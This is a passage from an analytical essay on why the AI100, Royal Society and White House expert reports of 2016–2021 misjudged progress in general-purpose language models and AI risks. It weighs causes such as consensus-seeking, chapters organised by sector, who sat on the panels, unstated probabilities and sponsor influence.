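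The need for agreement explains other cases better. It may be why AAAI's 2009 report conveyed so little of the differences that Horvitz later recalled, and why IEEE dropped its chapter on general AI once members had to vote, though IEEE blamed the timetable. But requiring agreement doesn't exclude a grave possibility if enough participants take it seriously. The Future of Life Institute's 2017 principles each needed 90% support, and they still included a warning against assuming upper limits on AI.

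Outsiders can rarely see which of these things happened. Hilgartner (2000), in *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, compares expert advice to theatre, using three reports on diet and health from the US National Academy of Sciences. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the Academy cancelled the third before publication. Hilgartner found that the Academy's reports typically present a single view, and that confidentiality hides disagreements that outsiders could use to build a rival account. The Academy does publish descriptions of its internal workings, but they portray an orderly process carried out by disinterested people.

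Hilgartner does not conclude that everything should be open, because members who know they have an audience may move the awkward conversations elsewhere. But his point also applies to AI100, where most of what is publicly known about the first panel's discussions comes from Grosz and Stone, who were in charge. Seeking agreement probably made these reports blander and hid how far their authors differed. It has not been shown to have caused the worst mistakes, and it is unlikely to have produced the two boldest sentences.

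### Chapters by sector

AI100's panel divided its subject into eight domains, which made it easy to miss anything that belonged to all of them. Language technology comes up under household robots, education and entertainment, each time as one aid among several. A tool that modestly improves all eight domains can look minor in every chapter even if it is the most important one in the report. Oreskes, Oppenheimer and Jamieson also list the division into chapters among the features that make climate assessments cautious.

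The Standing Committee had considered other plans, including an in-depth study of a single technology, with natural language processing as one of two examples. A panel with that task would have been better placed to notice that neural networks were taking over translation, speech recognition and image captioning at the same time. But even that panel would have had to guess what came next, because GPT-2 was still more than two years away.

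The comparisons don't support the idea that dividing reports by sector contributed much to the capability misses. The Royal Society's group organised its report around machine learning itself but still did not expect general-purpose models. AI100's second panel organised its report around questions but still underrated these models. The sector chapters seem to be more a result of the belief that AI would consist of separate systems than a cause of it.

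Organising work by sector may have harmed the panels' coverage of risks. A faked recording can be a prank, a fraud, propaganda or sexual abuse, so it has no obvious place in a list of sectors. The 2019 cybersecurity workshop avoided this problem because it covered attack and defence wherever they occurred.

### Taking present methods as the limit

AI100's panel wrote that AI improves in "a continual, incremental way" and does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue". Two years later Grosz and Stone went further, writing that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They thought an AI able to drive a car should not be expected to fold laundry, because the two jobs needed "very different algorithms and capabilities".

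That was true of the systems of 2018. In October 2024, however, Waymo described an experimental driving system built on Google's Gemini, and five months later Google DeepMind presented a version of Gemini that controls robot arms and can fold paper. Researchers now start both projects from the same general-purpose model, although each system needed its own further training and neither shows that such a model can reliably drive a car or fold a shirt.

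This habit is hard to blame for the misses, because a panel that took the methods of 2016 as a limit should have been too cautious about everything, and this one was far too optimistic about cars. Both errors make sense if the panel projected each application's recent progress forward separately. Driverless cars had improved very quickly, while language systems had improved steadily without becoming general, and the panel expected both trends to continue. It did not consider that progress in one application might carry over to the rest, or that the remaining problems in driving might be harder than those already solved.

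Belief in gradual progress caused a further problem, because steady improvement in a method can produce a sudden change in what people can do with it. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. If a system gets each step right with probability *q*, it completes the task with probability *q*²⁰:

| Each step right | Whole task right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
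| 99% | 82% |

Slow gains on single steps can look to a customer like a useless product suddenly becoming useful. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities arise this way, because tests give no credit for nearly right answers. The panel had allowed for this possibility, but it cited AI's gradual pace as a reason people would find it easier to adapt.

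This is the most convincing explanation for the capability misses, but it is hardly an institutional habit. AI100's second panel, professional forecasters and the 352 researchers surveyed by AI Impacts all made some version of the same mistake with text and mathematics. It was not a fixed doctrine at AI100 either. Four people, including Stone and the present chair of the Standing Committee, changed their emphasis after seeing the evidence. Their paper *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) calls for research into "the basis for sudden advances in AI capabilities".

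### Who sat on the panels

AI100's 2016 panel had 17 members, 13 of them listed at universities. The others worked at Microsoft Research, the Allen Institute for AI, the robot maker Rethink Robotics, and X, the lab where Google's parent company tries ambitious projects. None came from DeepMind or OpenAI. University researchers could not train the largest networks, so they may have had less sense of what more computing power would do.

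OpenAI had no member on the first AI100 panel because its founders announced the company in December 2015, after the panel had started work. DeepMind's absence may not explain the panel's miss on language models, since the Royal Society's group included DeepMind's chief executive and did no better. At the time, DeepMind was best known for programs that learned to play games. The second AI100 panel included Craig Boutilier, a researcher from Google, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who was also advising OpenAI on policy, but it still suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be ending.

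Closeness to the industry may have made the panel's forecasts about cars worse. Astro Teller ran X, which was then developing Google's self-driving cars. Stone had studied how driverless cars could cross a junction without traffic lights, which may help explain the forecast about traffic jams. Both knew the technology far better than most people and had reasons to believe in it. This is only a suspicion, because nobody outside the panel knows who wrote which passage.

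Similar training matters more than any single employer. If *n* people make estimates whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent people. With 17 members and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9. Adding members with the same background hardly helps, since even a thousand of them would count as fewer than two. Lawyers and philosophers add independent views on questions such as fairness or liability, but hardly any on how far deep learning would go.

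Membership explains moderately well how the panels handled risks. The first panel included Milind Tambe, who used game theory to plan security patrols, but nobody known mainly for studying hackers. The second panel's more varied membership may have helped it cover social harms better.

Choosing members for their expertise can also bring in bias and conflicts of interest. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* warns that reforms meant to reduce these problems may be weakening America's expert panels. The trade-off is harder for AI panels than for most, because so many of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that sell them.

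### No numbers and nobody to check them

Members of a panel that avoids probabilities can agree on a sentence while expecting different things. One member who gives self-driving cars a 55% chance and another who gives them 95% can both accept the word "soon". They would have had to compare their estimates if the panel had required a number. Stating probabilities might also have exposed the conflict between AI100's overview and its transport chapter over traffic jams.

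But stating numbers makes errors visible without preventing them. People who did state numbers also underestimated AI's progress with text and mathematics, often badly. The IPCC is an even better test because it attaches probability ranges to its words and returns to the same questions every few years, yet Brysse and colleagues accuse it of understatement.

A duty to review past forecasts can't have affected AI100's first report, because AI100 had no earlier report to review. The lack of such a duty mattered more in 2021, when Littman and colleagues compared the two reports without scoring the forecasts. Checking the premise of "careful, unique construction" line by line against GPT-3 would have taken little effort and might have made them slower to dismiss deep learning, though this is a guess.

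### Surprise, sponsors and advice

Nearly everyone was surprised by the progress of language models, which mostly explains the panels' misses on that subject and leaves much less for institutional habits to explain. *Inside the AI Index* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes the third AI100 report as finding a technology that has outrun "both expectations and governance". General surprise doesn't explain the forecast about cars, the claim about superhuman robots or the neglect of hacking and faked video, since other people avoided each of these errors at about the same time.

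AI100's donors had asked for subjects that its first report left out or dismissed. In slides, AI100 (2015) called a document by its founder, Horvitz, the donors' "framing memo" and listed its topics, including warfare, criminal uses and loss of control. Pressure from sponsors therefore does not seem to explain the omissions, even though AI100 has industrial connections through Horvitz, who was a senior researcher at Microsoft. The sponsors' influence is easier to see in the report's tone. Horvitz expected delays and missed opportunities to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had voiced, and the first panel's overview has much the same balance.

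In other cases, the sponsor influenced the work by choosing the question, without any need for a conspiracy. The Department of Defense asked JASON about AI's potential uses, and JASON's report discusses military AI mainly as a use. The intelligence director's office requested a workshop on AI and cyber-attacks, and the workshop covered that topic.

Another possible defence, that the panels' job was to advise rather than forecast, is weak for AI100's first panel, whose charge asked about advances over the next 15 years. On risk, it might even count against the panel, because an adviser has more reason than a forecaster to mention unlikely disasters. Although a forecast that ignores a 5% chance of disaster will usually be right, a client who relies on it may be ruined.

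### Too few reports to be sure

Four reports with different habits show how little the comparison can settle.

| | AI100, 2016 | White House, 2016 | Royal Society, 2017 | AI100, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow charge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mainly chapters by sector | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wrote largely to correct fears | Yes | No | No | No |
| Link to DeepMind or OpenAI | None | None | DeepMind's chief executive | An adviser to OpenAI |
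| General-purpose models | Not expected | Not expected, but described as a sign to watch for | Not expected | Underrated |
| Danger from general AI | Dismissed | Discussed briefly | Left out | Not among its main dangers |

The row on general-purpose models is nearly the same for all four groups, so none of the habits listed above it can explain that result. The cause must be something the groups shared, and the obvious candidate is the evidence available in those years.

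The last row varies more, and only AI100's first panel dismissed the danger outright. It was also the only one of the four that wrote largely to correct fears, which fits the explanation above. But it was the only one with chapters by sector, too, and that doesn't plausibly explain the sentence about robots. Such coincidences are common in small samples. If seven habits each occurred in just one of four reports at random, the chance that at least one would occur in the report with the error is 1 − (3/4)⁷, or about 87%. The pattern alone would therefore prove very little, and the explanation is credible because of the panel's stated aims and Horvitz's memo.

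The four reports also don't count as independent evidence, because their authors had so much in common. No learned society report from the period foresaw general-purpose language models, so nobody can study how a society that did foresee them would have worked.

Better evidence may exist, because Horvitz promised in 2014 that Stanford would keep a public archive of AI100's reports, "deliberations, and related materials". If the archive includes the 2016 drafts, a historian could find out when the sentence about superhuman robots was added and whether any of the 17 panel members objected.
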